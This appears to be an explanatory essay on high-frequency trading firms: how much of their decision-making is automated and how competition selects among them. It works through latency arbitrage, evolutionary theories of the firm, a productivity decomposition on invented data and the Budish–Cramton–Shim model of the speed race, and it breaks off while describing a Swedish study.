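# High-frequency trading firms and what competition selects for when algorithms make most decisions

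## What high-frequency trading firms do and which decisions they automate

High-frequency trading firms use their own money to trade shares, futures and other financial instruments by algorithm. They can react to a market event within about a millionth of a second. They hold what they buy only briefly and usually end the day with small positions. They do about half of all trading in US shares. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2018) gave the same rough figure in *Material Signals* for US futures and for the most recently issued US government bonds, and about a tenth for foreign exchange.

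These firms have competed with one another for about two decades, and software sends almost every order they place. They are one of the few existing populations of largely automated organizations, so they may offer evidence of what competition favors in such organizations. Much of what outsiders know about their inner workings comes from MacKenzie, who interviewed 194 people for the 2018 study, 54 of them founders, employees or former employees of high-frequency trading firms. No list of such traders exists to sample from, so he started with people he had met at industry meetings or found through the trade press, and found others through them. He did not press anyone for trade secrets. His studies are therefore better evidence of how the trading works than of how common a given practice is.

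### From a price change to a reaction

Shares on a modern exchange trade through an order book, an electronic list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. A program called the matching engine keeps the book. If a new order matches an existing one at a price both sides accept, the engine executes a trade. Otherwise, it adds the new order to the book, behind earlier orders at the same price. Traders say an order "takes" liquidity if it executes at once and "makes" liquidity if it waits.

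MacKenzie (2019), in *How Algorithms Interact*, gives the example of an order book in which the highest bid for a share is $44.99 and the lowest offer is $45.00. The one-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. A market maker always keeps orders on both sides of it. If one trader sells to the market maker at $44.99 and another buys from it at $45.00, it earns a cent per share. Most US stock exchanges also pay a small rebate to the trader whose order was waiting in the book and charge a fee to the trader who filled it. Because the market maker earns so little on each share, the business only works at huge volumes.

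It also works only if the price doesn't move while the orders wait. A former high-frequency trader gave MacKenzie an example of what happens when it does, using the SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange) that tracks the S&P 500 index. The SPY trades in data centers in New Jersey, while a futures contract on the same index, the ES, trades near Chicago. The ES price usually moves first. Suppose it jumps by four ticks (a tick is the smallest amount the price can change).

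News of the jump has to travel about 1,200 kilometers. Light would take 4 milliseconds to cover that distance in empty space and nearly 6 in a glass fiber, so firms send the signal by microwave through the air. When it arrives, the algorithms of some firms immediately send orders to buy every SPY share still on offer at the old price, which traders call stale. The market makers who posted those offers receive the same signal, and their algorithms send cancellations. A buy order can trade at the stale price only if it reaches the matching engine before the cancellation does.

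A tick in the ES is a quarter of an index point, and one SPY share tracks about a tenth of the index, so a four-tick move in the ES is worth about ten cents per SPY share. A firm that trades 1,000 shares at the old price gains roughly $100 before fees, at the market maker's expense. If the market maker earns a cent on each share it buys and sells, it has to buy and sell another 10,000 shares to recover the loss.

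Profiting from a stale quote in this way is called latency arbitrage. Latency is the time between a market event and a firm's reaction to it. In December 2011 one of MacKenzie's interviewees regarded five microseconds (millionths of a second) as adequate, but by October 2016 the same person said a firm had to be under one. Relative latency, a firm's rank in speed among its rivals, matters more than the absolute figure because only the fastest firm wins the race. The *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, noted that firms want to be faster than competitors "even if only by a microsecond". Firms therefore rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own, a practice called colocation. Market makers need speed as much as the firms that pick off their quotes do. One market maker told MacKenzie that his need for it was "almost without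 exception defensive in nature".

### Which firms count

The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) described high-frequency trading as a broad term with no precise legal definition in the US. European law does define it, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps the wording in its handbook. Under the FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry, trading qualifies if the firm has infrastructure meant to minimize latency, such as colocation, its system handles individual orders without human intervention, and it sends messages at a high rate during the day. According to Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, one way to meet the rate requirement is to average only two messages per second in a single instrument, or about 61,000 over a full London trading day.

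These rules describe a technique, which a company may use for a small part of its business. A definition of the firm is more useful for comparing companies. A high-frequency trading firm trades its own money by algorithm, reacts very fast, holds positions briefly and usually ends the day with small ones. Researchers use much the same traits. Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, lists speed, low inventories, large numbers of trades and a tendency to close positions by the end of the day.

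A quantitative hedge fund also trades by algorithm, but it invests other people's money for a fee and commonly holds positions for days or months, so a microsecond seldom matters to it. A broker's execution algorithm may be nearly as fast as a high-frequency trader's, but it carries out a customer's decision by cutting one large order into many small ones, so that other traders will not notice a big buyer and raise their prices. A bank's trading desk typically deals with the bank's own clients. In *Why Hasn’t High-Frequency Trading Swept the Board?*, MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues drew on 321 interviews to contrast two ways of organizing a market, one that combines high-frequency trading with open, anonymous order books and another that rests on the relationship between dealer and client. The SEC observed that a firm with no clients has nobody to pressure it into trading when conditions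 turn bad. Some desks are also classed as high-frequency traders. Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017), in *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, include the proprietary desks of larger financial companies if they trade like high-frequency firms.

High-frequency trading firms use different strategies. Boehmer and colleagues used regulatory data that identified 31 such firms in Canada in 2010 and 2011. They extracted three common strategies from the timing of the firms' orders, trades and cancellations. These looked like market making, arbitrage between exchanges and short-term bets on the direction of prices. Fourteen firms followed one of the three and did 79% of the group's trading by volume. The other seventeen didn't fit any of them.

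Some of the best-known firms fit the definition only in part. Jane Street, a New York firm, has a large business in exchange-traded funds. A trader who buys such a fund and sells the shares inside it, to capture a difference in price, has a hedged position that may last several days or more, according to the SEC. A firm that does a lot of this can be fast, automated and proprietary and still fail the end-of-day test. Jane Street has also been working with satellite images, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, an October 2026 article on a financial careers site, and it is hard to see how a satellite image could inform a reaction within a microsecond. Hudson River Trading says it supplies liquidity both on public markets and directly to clients, and supplying clients directly is a dealer's business. For firms like these, company-wide revenue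 is an upper bound on what high-frequency trading earns.

High-frequency trading grew along with electronic exchanges. Until the mid-1990s almost every US share trade needed people, on the telephone or on a trading floor. One early exception was Instinet, which let institutional investors trade with each other by teletype in the 1970s. The Cato Institute's *Trading, from Open-Outcry to Microwave Wireless* traces the next steps, from Automated Trading Desk, which the finance professor David Whitcomb founded in 1989, to Island, an electronic venue that attracted day traders in the late 1990s. MacKenzie's *A Material Political Economy* (2016) ranks Automated Trading Desk among the earliest and most important high-frequency trading firms. Island published its order book as a stream of small updates that programs could read, a format other exchanges later copied. Breckenfelder dates the start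 of the industry proper to the mid-2000s. Its share of US equity trading passed 60% in 2009 and had fallen to about 50% by 2017. From 2011 the fastest firms began sending their Chicago signals by microwave instead of fiber, and over the following decade a growing number of firms turned to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. By 2026 the largest firms were renting computing power on contracts worth billions of dollars.

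### Who or what decides

Software alone decides whether to place or cancel an individual order. For *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews and on fieldwork inside a London firm. They report that people develop the algorithms, which then decide whether to buy or sell. A person could hardly make these decisions, because reacting to anything on a screen takes about a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds. An article in ScienceNordic cites estimates that fully automated algorithms send 99% of all orders in some markets.

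The software often does only a simple calculation in that time. MacKenzie found four kinds of signal in wide use: moves in index futures, changes in the share's order book, changes in its order books on other exchanges, and moves in related instruments. One market maker told him these four were "about 99% of everything". Firms mostly feed the signals into what amounts to a linear regression, a weighted sum that predicts the price a moment ahead.

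People choose how much weight the algorithms give each signal, how wide a spread they quote and how many shares they carry. One of MacKenzie's interviewees described giving extra weight to orders from whichever exchange was fastest. Another had programmed his firm's algorithms to give less weight to one big order than to several small ones of the same total size, because a lone big order is more likely to be a bluff that its sender means to cancel. Choices like these take a few lines of code and affect every later order. Some problems have non-technical fixes. A former trader said that a firm whose orders are slow because it shares an entry point to the exchange with a busier rival needs to know whom to call.

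Strategy research is the layer that has changed most. MacKenzie was surprised by how little his interviewees used machine learning to predict prices. Market-making algorithms had to act too quickly to use it, and the patterns that slower algorithms exploited were often so faint that learning methods struggled to separate them from noise. Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 staff that Min and Borch studied, was an early exception. From 2014 it used only machine learning to trade, and the system developed its strategies from the data it received. Staff remained responsible for testing, data quality and measures to stop the system from manipulating the market. Min and Borch thought most algorithms elsewhere still carried out instructions that people had written.

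By 2026, firms were building models that generate the strategies themselves, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a notice of a book by Christian Borch based on more than 200 interviews. McMurray describes machine-learning strategies as dominant. He reports that the British firm XTX Markets has over 25,000 of the processors used to train such models, that Jane Street runs separate internships for machine-learning research and engineering, and that Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI labs. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, specifically addressed AI in a briefing on algorithmic trading, citing its "extended use" (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, interprets the briefing as expecting firms to consider AI's influence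 on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

This makes the direction clear but the extent much less clear, since McMurray's figures come from firms' own websites and job listings, where they have good reason to impress recruits. It is also unclear how much of the research AI agents now do by themselves. McMurray mentions firms training their own language models, but in his account people, called "machine learning quants", use them to build trading models. A firm can use a model to find its strategies and still have people decide what the model should learn from and whether to trust the result. Deciding whether to trust it has become harder. *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems* (2022), a study with 213 interviews, found that certain kinds of machine learning give little insight into how and why the system produces its trading rules.

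People set **risk limits** and software enforces them. A stop-loss order closes a position automatically once losses pass a preset level. Other programs compare two data feeds and halt trading if they disagree. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, many firms' systems withdrew from the market under rules like these, which their staff had written long before.

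**Shutting a strategy down.** People can also decide to make an emergency stop, but they are slow. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital's network provider used. The firm's algorithms kept trading from a computer beside the exchange near Chicago, but the staff in London lost the fast connection they used to monitor them. The head of trading conferred with engineers, the network provider and the exchange, concluded that the slower backup was inadequate, and pressed the "kill switch", which cancels all outstanding orders. This took almost 30 minutes from alert to completion. The trading itself was working normally, and Min and Borch expect that the firm would have responded much faster to a critical failure. Firms have disclosed little about the less urgent decision to retire a strategy for good because it no longer earns enough.

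**Capital and hiring.** The evidence is thinnest here, but it suggests that people make these decisions. The firms Min and Borch interviewed test a strategy on past data and then increase its size only gradually. Many smaller firms trade their owners' personal money, so the owners supervise closely. A formula may well divide capital among running strategies from day to day, but the owners decide how much the firm risks in total. The firms compete hard for mathematicians and engineers, and none of these accounts describes software choosing whom to hire.

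### What "largely automated" means

European law defines algorithmic trading broadly. The FCA's *algorithmic trading* entry covers cases where a computer determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* includes cases where an automated system makes decisions at any one stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that trading counts even if a person would intervene, as long as an algorithm sets at least one parameter for a purpose other than routing or later processing. By this standard, a trader who chooses the share and the amount but lets a program choose the moment is trading algorithmically. This definition may suit a supervisor, but it is too broad to describe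 an organization.

Under a stricter test, a firm is largely automated if software makes more than half of the firm's decisions in a day without a person approving each one. Placing, changing or canceling an order counts as one decision, and so does each change to a setting, a limit, a budget or the staff.

If a hypothetical firm's software sends 5 million orders a day and its people make 20 decisions, *M*/*N* is 5,000,000 divided by 5,000,020, or 99.9996%. The firm easily meets the criterion that algorithms make most decisions.

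Decisions can also be weighted by their stakes, meaning the difference in money between choosing well and choosing badly. Suppose the stakes are 10 cents per order, or $500,000 for all the orders. Suppose also that 18 of the human decisions are routine and worth $5,000 each, while two are worth $1 million each: whether to double the capital behind one strategy, and whether to put a new model into live trading. The human decisions add up to $2.09 million, so software accounts for only 19% of the total stakes. If each order is worth $1 instead, software accounts for 71%. No firm publishes the data needed to tell which estimate is closer.

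A deeper problem with the weighted figure is that the stakes of different decisions overlap. When someone changes a setting in the morning and the software sends a million orders under it by the afternoon, the same money depends on both the human decision and the automated ones. Orders that run on the same code also go wrong together, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, so adding up their stakes separately understates the damage a single bad software release can do. A simple count of decisions is crude, but it can be measured.

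The shift toward machine learning doesn't show up in the count. If the imaginary firm let software decide when a new model goes live and changed nothing else, it would still be 99.9996% automated by count. Its automated share measured by consequence, with orders at 10 cents each, would rise from 19% to 58%.

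## What selection among firms means and how it can be measured

The reaction time that one of MacKenzie's interviewees thought adequate in 2011 was at least five times too slow by 2016. An industry can speed up like this because every firm stays in business and buys better equipment, or because slow firms close or lose trades to fast ones, even if no firm improves. The average reaction time falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the average alone what competition selects for.

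Selection is a change in the make-up of a population of firms that happens because firms with some traits grow more or survive more often than firms without them. In adaptation, the population changes because existing firms change their own traits. Imitation is adaptation by copying, as when firms followed one another onto microwave links after 2011. Luck is success that doesn't come from a trait that would help the firm again. Luck can look like selection, because firms that close at random may happen to be slower than the ones that stay.

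*The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) compares a set of entities with the set that comes after it, and calls the process selection only if the mix in the later set depends on the properties of the earlier members in their environment. It also uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* a property. If fast firms survive because they also have more capital, there is selection of fast firms but no selection for speed.

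Researchers have made this kind of mistake before, attributing an effect of organizations' size to their age. In *Research*, a summary of his own work, the sociologist Michael Hannan recalls an early finding, repeated in many later studies, that organizations are less likely to fail as they get older. In 1994 he and two colleagues accounted for changes in organizations' size as they aged, and the pattern reversed.

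### Survival without foresight

Economists often assume that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule under uncertainty. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap, so no one can tell in advance which action will be most profitable. He argued that economists could still predict what kinds of firm would prevail, because firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, however they made their decisions.

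In his example, a few thousand travelers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long all the traffic is on that road, and an observer might credit the remaining drivers with foresight. If someone moves the gasoline to a different road, the traffic pattern changes even though no driver has changed course. Similarly, firms that seem to have adapted to their environment may just have happened to suit it.

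The firms that survive this test need not be very good. Alchian compared it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Latency arbitrage is almost literally such a race. Competition can only select among methods that firms actually try, so the record of which firms survived cannot show whether an untried method would have been better.

Alchian borrowed a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how much luck can explain. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A long run of success proves little unless we know how many players started. Alchian added that we also need to know the size, risk and frequency of their bets.

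Trading more often makes a firm's results depend much less on luck. Suppose a trader wins 51% of its bets, all of equal size and at even odds. If it makes one bet a day, it has about a 60% chance of being ahead after 250 days, compared with nearly 50% for a trader with no skill. If it makes 10,000 independent bets a day, it has about a 98% chance of being ahead after one day. Real trades are not independent, since many run on the same code and respond to the same price move, so the true advantage is smaller. But luck in individual trades should still matter less to these firms than to most investors. Luck probably matters more in their few large decisions, such as which exchange to build a fast link to.

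Alchian didn't think firms were as passive as his travelers. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some innovate by accident because they copy badly. They also proceed by trial and error, but he thought this leads to the best available action only if a firm can compare the results of different actions and can reach the best one by steady improvement. He pictured a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and can't see that another rock is higher. When conditions keep changing, a firm can't reliably compare actions either, because it can't tell whether its new action or the new conditions produced the result.

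High-frequency trading firms are better placed than the businesses he had in mind, because their tests on past data and small first trades give them thousands of results in a day. But past data can't show how rivals would have responded, and rivals may not notice a small trial.

### Inertia and routines

How much of an industry's change comes from selection depends partly on how easily its firms can adapt. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) that most organizations adapt poorly. They have spent money on equipment and specialists that they can't easily put to another use. Their leaders see only part of what is happening. Reorganizations immediately hurt particular people, who resist them, while the benefits come later and are spread across the whole organization. Long-standing norms rule out some options before anyone considers them.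 Laws can make it costly to enter a new business or leave an old one. The stronger these obstacles are, the more of the change in a population has to come from some organizations replacing others.

Later work on technology companies gives this some support. Hannan and his colleagues followed nearly 200 young high-tech firms in Silicon Valley. Hannan reports that changing the assumptions behind how a firm employed its people seriously disrupted it and raised its risk of failure.

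The argument applies to some traits of high-frequency trading firms more than others. Staff can quickly change the weight an algorithm gives to a signal, so inertia is low. Building a chain of microwave towers takes years, and the towers have few other uses. This suggests that firms adapt quickly in how they use signals, and that selection plays a larger part in traits that depend on expensive infrastructure. But a firm that can rent space on someone else's link has less inertia than one that must build its own.

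Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined both processes in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines, or settled ways of doing things, and keep a routine as long as it earns enough. If profits fall short, they look for a new one, either by doing research or by copying another firm. Profitable firms also expand, so a good routine can spread because the firm that has it grows or because others adopt it. Their later review, *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), again describes learning and selection as jointly shaping the routines that govern what firms do.

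Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen developed the comparison by treating the firm as the organism that carries the routines. Most of a firm's routines succeed or fail together because the firm's profits and losses affect them all. Hodgson and Knudsen define a routine as a capacity, so it still exists when nobody is at work. It can spread to another firm when employees change jobs or consultants pass on what they have seen, but the copy is usually imperfect.

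Software makes copying much easier within a firm, where a program can run unchanged on a thousand machines. Secrecy makes copying between firms harder. An employee who leaves may take an idea along but can't lawfully take the code, so the new employer has to rebuild it. Trading firms therefore copy one another only roughly, and Alchian expected rough copying to produce accidental innovations.

### Trading strategies as competing populations

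Two accounts apply this kind of thinking directly to financial markets. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who had co-founded a trading company, treated each strategy as a species in *Market Force, Ecology and Evolution* (2002). The capital behind the strategy corresponds to the size of the population. If traders reinvest their profits, the capital follows the same kind of equation that biologists use for predators and prey:

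d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the capital in strategy *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the rate at which it would grow if it were very small and had the market to itself. The term *a*ᵢⱼ is how much each unit of capital in strategy *j* changes that rate. Latency arbitrage and market making fit the predator-prey pattern well. More capital in market making means more quotes that can go stale, so *a*ᵢⱼ is positive when *i* is latency arbitrage and *j* is market making. More capital in latency arbitrage means more losses for market makers, so the term is negative when the two are swapped. More capital in either strategy also lowers that strategy's own growth rate, since, for example, ten firms chasing one stale quote can't all get it.

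A strategy's return depends on what other traders are doing, so no strategy is good or bad in itself. Farmer roughly estimated that competition takes years to decades to remove an inefficiency from a market. But his model is about the flow of capital, and a high-frequency trading firm may be limited by its place in the order queue long before it runs out of capital.

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), the finance professor Andrew Lo treats groups of market participants that behave alike, such as market makers, pension funds and hedge funds, as species that compete for profit opportunities as animals compete for food. Lo expected strategies to decline when market conditions become unfavorable and sometimes to become profitable again when favorable conditions return. A strategy that has disappeared may therefore be dormant, and a firm that kept the code can use it again.

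### The firm, the strategy and the code

Competition can remove a whole firm, one of its strategies or a piece of code within a strategy, and these can turn over at very different speeds. If ten firms each start the year with 400 strategies, retire 300 of them by December and stay in business, three-quarters of the strategies have gone. Someone who counted strategies would conclude that competition was intense, even though no firm had exited.

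Strategies can also outlive their firm if another firm buys it and keeps its software. Code can also outlive the strategies that use it. The program that reads an exchange's data feed may serve hundreds of strategies, and engineers may keep it for years, even if it is poorly written, because those strategies are making money.

Selection also works differently at each level. A firm closes when it runs out of money or its owners decide to invest elsewhere. Inside the firm, managers compare strategies and drop the weak ones, often before they have lost much. Engineers test code and reject some of it before it places any orders. Most selection inside the firm is thus deliberate, like a breeder's, because people choose the criterion and apply it themselves or through software. They may keep a strategy that loses money if it reduces the risk of the others.

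Hannan and Freeman noted that selection among the parts of a system can usually be redescribed as adaptation by the whole. A firm that drops 300 strategies and keeps the best 100 has adapted by selecting among its strategies. Whether trading firms change by selection or adaptation therefore isn't well defined until we specify the unit, such as the strategy or the firm. Fast turnover of code is weak evidence of strong selection among firms. It may even help firms survive longer, since they can discard a failing strategy without going out of business.

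### A worked example

Economists who study factories have a standard way to separate these effects. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) divides the change in an industry's average productivity into five parts. The method works for any trait one can measure in every firm, including reaction time.

In an invented market, firms A, B and C trade at the start, then C leaves and D enters. Reaction times are in microseconds, and each firm's share is its share of trading volume.

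| Firm | Share before | Reaction time before | Share after | Reaction time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 60% | 8 |
| B | 30% | 20 | 30% | 15 |
| C | 20% | 40 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 10% | 25 |
| Weighted average | | 19 | | 11.8 |

The average falls by 7.2 microseconds. Write *s* for a firm's share, *p* for its reaction time and *P* for the weighted average, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The formula is then

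Δ*P* = Σ *s*₀Δ*p* + Σ (*p*₀ − *P*₀)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ *s*₁(*p*₁ − *P*₀) − Σ *s*₀(*p*₀ − *P*₀)

The first three sums cover the firms that stay, the fourth covers entrants and the last covers firms that leave.

- **Improvement within firms:** A gets 2 microseconds faster and B gets 5 faster. Weighted by their original shares, this is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.5.
- **Shifts of share:** A was 9 microseconds faster than the average and gains 10 percentage points, which gives −9 × 0.1 = −0.9. B's share doesn't change.
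- **Interaction:** A improves and grows at the same time, which adds −2 × 0.1 = −0.2.
- **Entry:** D is 6 microseconds slower than the old average and takes a tenth of the market, so it raises the average by 0.6.
- **Exit:** C was 21 microseconds slower than the average and had a fifth of the market, so its departure contributes −0.2 × 21 = −4.2.

Exit accounts for 58% of the fall and improvement within firms for 35%. The exit term is −4.2 whether C closed because it was slow or because its founder retired, so the calculation can't establish that selection caused most of the fall. If one of the three firms left at random, it would be the slowest one time in three. Chance is easier to rule out in a larger population. If 10 of 30 firms left at random, all ten would come from the slower half only about once in 10,000 times.

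The improvement within firms is just as ambiguous. Suppose A began with two strategies of equal volume, one reacting in 8 microseconds and the other in 12, then closed the slower one and moved all its trading to the faster. Its average reaction time falls from 10 microseconds to 8, which contributes −1.0 to the within-firm term, although neither strategy got any faster. The formula counts this selection among the firm's strategies as adaptation by the firm. Separating the two requires repeating the calculation with strategies in place of firms.

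An average in microseconds also doesn't measure relative latency. If A, B and C had all halved their reaction times and kept their shares, the average would have fallen by 9.5 microseconds. All of that fall would have come from changes within each firm, and the firms' ranking by speed would have stayed the same.

The split also depends on the formula. Foster and colleagues describe another version, close to one the economists Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev had used, which weights each firm by its average share over the two periods and compares it with the average of the old and new industry figures. Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, argue that such methods bias the entry and exit terms. They instead compare entrants and leavers with the surviving firms in the same period. The results for the invented market under each method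 are as follows.

| Part of the change | Foster and colleagues | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement within firms | −2.50 | −2.60 | −3.50 |
| Shifts of share | −0.90 | −0.64 | +0.08 |
| Interaction | −0.20 | – | – |
| Entry | +0.60 | +0.96 | +1.47 |
| Exit | −4.20 | −4.92 | −5.25 |
| Total | −7.20 | −7.20 | −7.20 |

Exit is the largest part in every column. The effect of shifting shares disappears under Melitz and Polanec's method because B, the smaller survivor, gained more microseconds than A and narrowed the gap. The methods can also give very different results on real data. In Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that the bias in the entry and exit terms was as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

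### What data the calculation needs

The calculation needs the market share and reaction time of every firm in the market at each date, including firms that have since closed. A calculation using only today's firms would include A and B at the start, with an average of 13.75 microseconds, and A, B and D at the end, with an average of 11.8. The average would appear to fall by about 2 microseconds instead of 7.2. This is survivorship bias, and here it hides the largest part of the change.

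The list must also track firms through mergers and name changes, or it will record exits that never happened. It must distinguish between firms that have stopped trading one stock, left one market, or closed. Shares of volume are safer weights than shares of trading revenue, because a firm that loses money has negative revenue, and a negative share doesn't make sense as a weight.

Measurement errors distort results most when they affect both the trait and the share. Foster and colleagues give the example of output per hour in a factory, with shares based on hours worked. If a factory's recorded hours are too high in one period, its measured productivity is too low and its share too high, and their main method then overstates the improvement within factories. Revenue per share traded would have the same problem if the weights were also based on volume. Reaction time avoids it because it is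 measured from timestamps, not volume.

Studies tend to find a small role for entry and exit when they compare one year with the next, and a large role when they cover longer periods. In the US manufacturing data that Foster and colleagues review, factories that closed within a year had employed only 2% of workers at the start of that year, while those that closed within ten years had employed 28% at the start of that period. A longer period also gives entrants time to learn and the weakest time to fail.

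The choice of years can even reverse the result. Changes in productivity within individual US factories reduced overall productivity growth between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, but raised it substantially between 1982 and 1987. Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2019), in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, applied the same method to factories in Chile and Korea and found that entry and exit contributed a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. A single decomposition of trading firms over a few calm years would therefore be a poor guide to how the industry changes in general.

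No one appears to have published such a decomposition for high-frequency trading firms. Regulators could probably come closest, because their records can link orders to the firms that sent them. The Canadian data that Boehmer and colleagues used had this link, but covered only two years, which is too short to see much exit. Other researchers have measured entry, exit or the persistence of performance separately. Their studies cover different markets and years, so the results can't simply be added together.

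## How small differences in speed decide who earns the revenue

In a race for a stale quote, a firm that arrives a microsecond too late gets nothing, whereas in most businesses a company that is slightly worse than the leader earns slightly less. A tiny lead in speed can therefore be worth as much as a large one.

### A model of the race

The standard model of this competition comes from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013; journal version 2015). They blamed the way exchanges handle orders, which is one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if many firms learn the same news at the same instant, one of them has to come first. In their data, related prices move together over periods a person would notice, but the correlation breaks down over milliseconds.

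The model has a single share and *N* equally fast trading firms. Investors arrive at random, λᵢ times an hour on average, and each pays half the bid-ask spread, *s*/2, to whoever is quoting. The share's value also jumps at random, λⱼ times an hour on average, and every firm sees each jump at once. One firm quotes. When a jump makes its quote stale, it tries to cancel while the other *N* − 1 firms try to trade against the quote, which traders call sniping. All *N* messages arrive together and the exchange processes them in random order, so each firm has a 1/*N* chance of being first.

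If the value jumps by more than half the spread, the stale quote is worth the size of the jump minus *s*/2 to the firm that hits it. Write *L* for the average of this gain over all jumps, counting small jumps as zero. The prize is then λⱼ*L* an hour, and a sniper expects to earn

λⱼ*L* / *N*.

The quoting firm collects half the spread from investors but loses each race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, so it expects

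λᵢ*s*/2 − λⱼ*L*(*N* − 1)/*N*.

If quoting paid better than sniping, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the quoting. If it paid worse, nobody would quote until the spread widened. The spread therefore settles where the two expressions are equal, and rearranging gives

λᵢ*s*/2 = λⱼ*L*.

The number of firms cancels out of the equation, and reaction time doesn't appear in it. However many firms there are, investors pay an amount equal to the whole prize, and each firm, including the one that quotes, earns 1/*N* of it.

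Suppose the quote is always for 100 shares, investors trade against it 90 times an hour, and the price jumps by 5 cents ten times an hour. Half the spread, *h*, must satisfy 90*h* = 10(5 − *h*), so *h* is half a cent and the spread is one cent. Each race is worth 4.5 cents a share, or $4.50, so the ten races are worth $45 an hour. With five firms, the one that quotes earns $45 from investors, loses eight of the ten races at a cost of $36, and keeps $9. Each of the other four wins two races and also makes $9.

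Now suppose that being fast costs a firm $3 an hour. Five firms would each clear $6, so others enter. Entry stops at 15 firms, when each earns $3 and spends $3. Together they spend $45 an hour on speed, all of which investors pay through the spread. In its summary of the result, the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, also says that competition uses up the firms' net gains and investors bear the cost.

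The firms would be better off if they could all agree to stay slow. If two firms compete and neither buys the equipment, they split the $45 and get $22.50 each. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $42 after paying for the equipment. If both buy it, they split the revenue equally again, but each keeps only $19.50 after the cost. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore classes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma.

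The model predicts an arms race but not a lasting winner, because its firms are identical and chance decides each race. To stay ahead, a firm needs something its rivals can't buy at the same price. Colocation doesn't qualify, since exchanges sell it to anyone who pays, but it does give the exchanges a share of the revenue the firms compete for. In *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) concluded from a model of competing US exchanges that the exchanges earn substantial profits on colocation and fast data feeds, even though competition holds down their trading fees.

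### What a lead of one microsecond is worth

Real firms differ in speed, and a single firm's reaction time also varies from race to race. Suppose two firms' reaction times are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and one firm is faster by *d* on average. The difference between their times then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the faster firm wins with probability

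Φ(*d* / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The average reaction times themselves don't matter, only the gap between them. Ten microseconds against 11 gives the same odds as 1,000 against 1,001.

If one firm is 1 microsecond faster on average and each firm's response time has a standard deviation of 2 microseconds, the faster firm wins about 64% of races. It wins about 51% if the standard deviation is 20 microseconds, and loses only about one race in 5,000 if it is 0.2. A small lead therefore becomes more valuable as firms make their timing more consistent, and a firm that reduces its variation without reducing its average may be helping a faster rival.

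The lead also matters when there are more competitors. With a standard deviation of 2 microseconds and four equally matched rivals, a firm that is 1 microsecond faster wins about 33% of races, and each rival wins about 17%. Of the $45 an hour in the earlier example, the leader takes in about $15 and each rival about $7.50. If speed costs every firm $9 an hour, the leader makes $6 an hour and each rival loses $1.50. Free entry can't eliminate the leader's profit as long as no other firm can buy the same speed.

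### Revenue and rank in Sweden

Testing this requires data on both the speed and the revenue of individual firms. Sweden's financial regulator had records that name the firms behind trades in Swedish shares on every trading venue. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues used these records in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017; journal version 2019) to follow 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from January 2010 to December 2014.

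The researchers included firms that traded at least 10 million kronor a day on 50 or more days and either belonged to a European lobby group for high-frequency traders or said on their websites that they did this kind of trading. All 16 firms operated internationally, and none had its headquarters in Sweden. The lobby group formed only in June 2011, so the method might have missed firms that closed before then. But when the researchers identified firms by their trading behavior instead, they got almost the same list.

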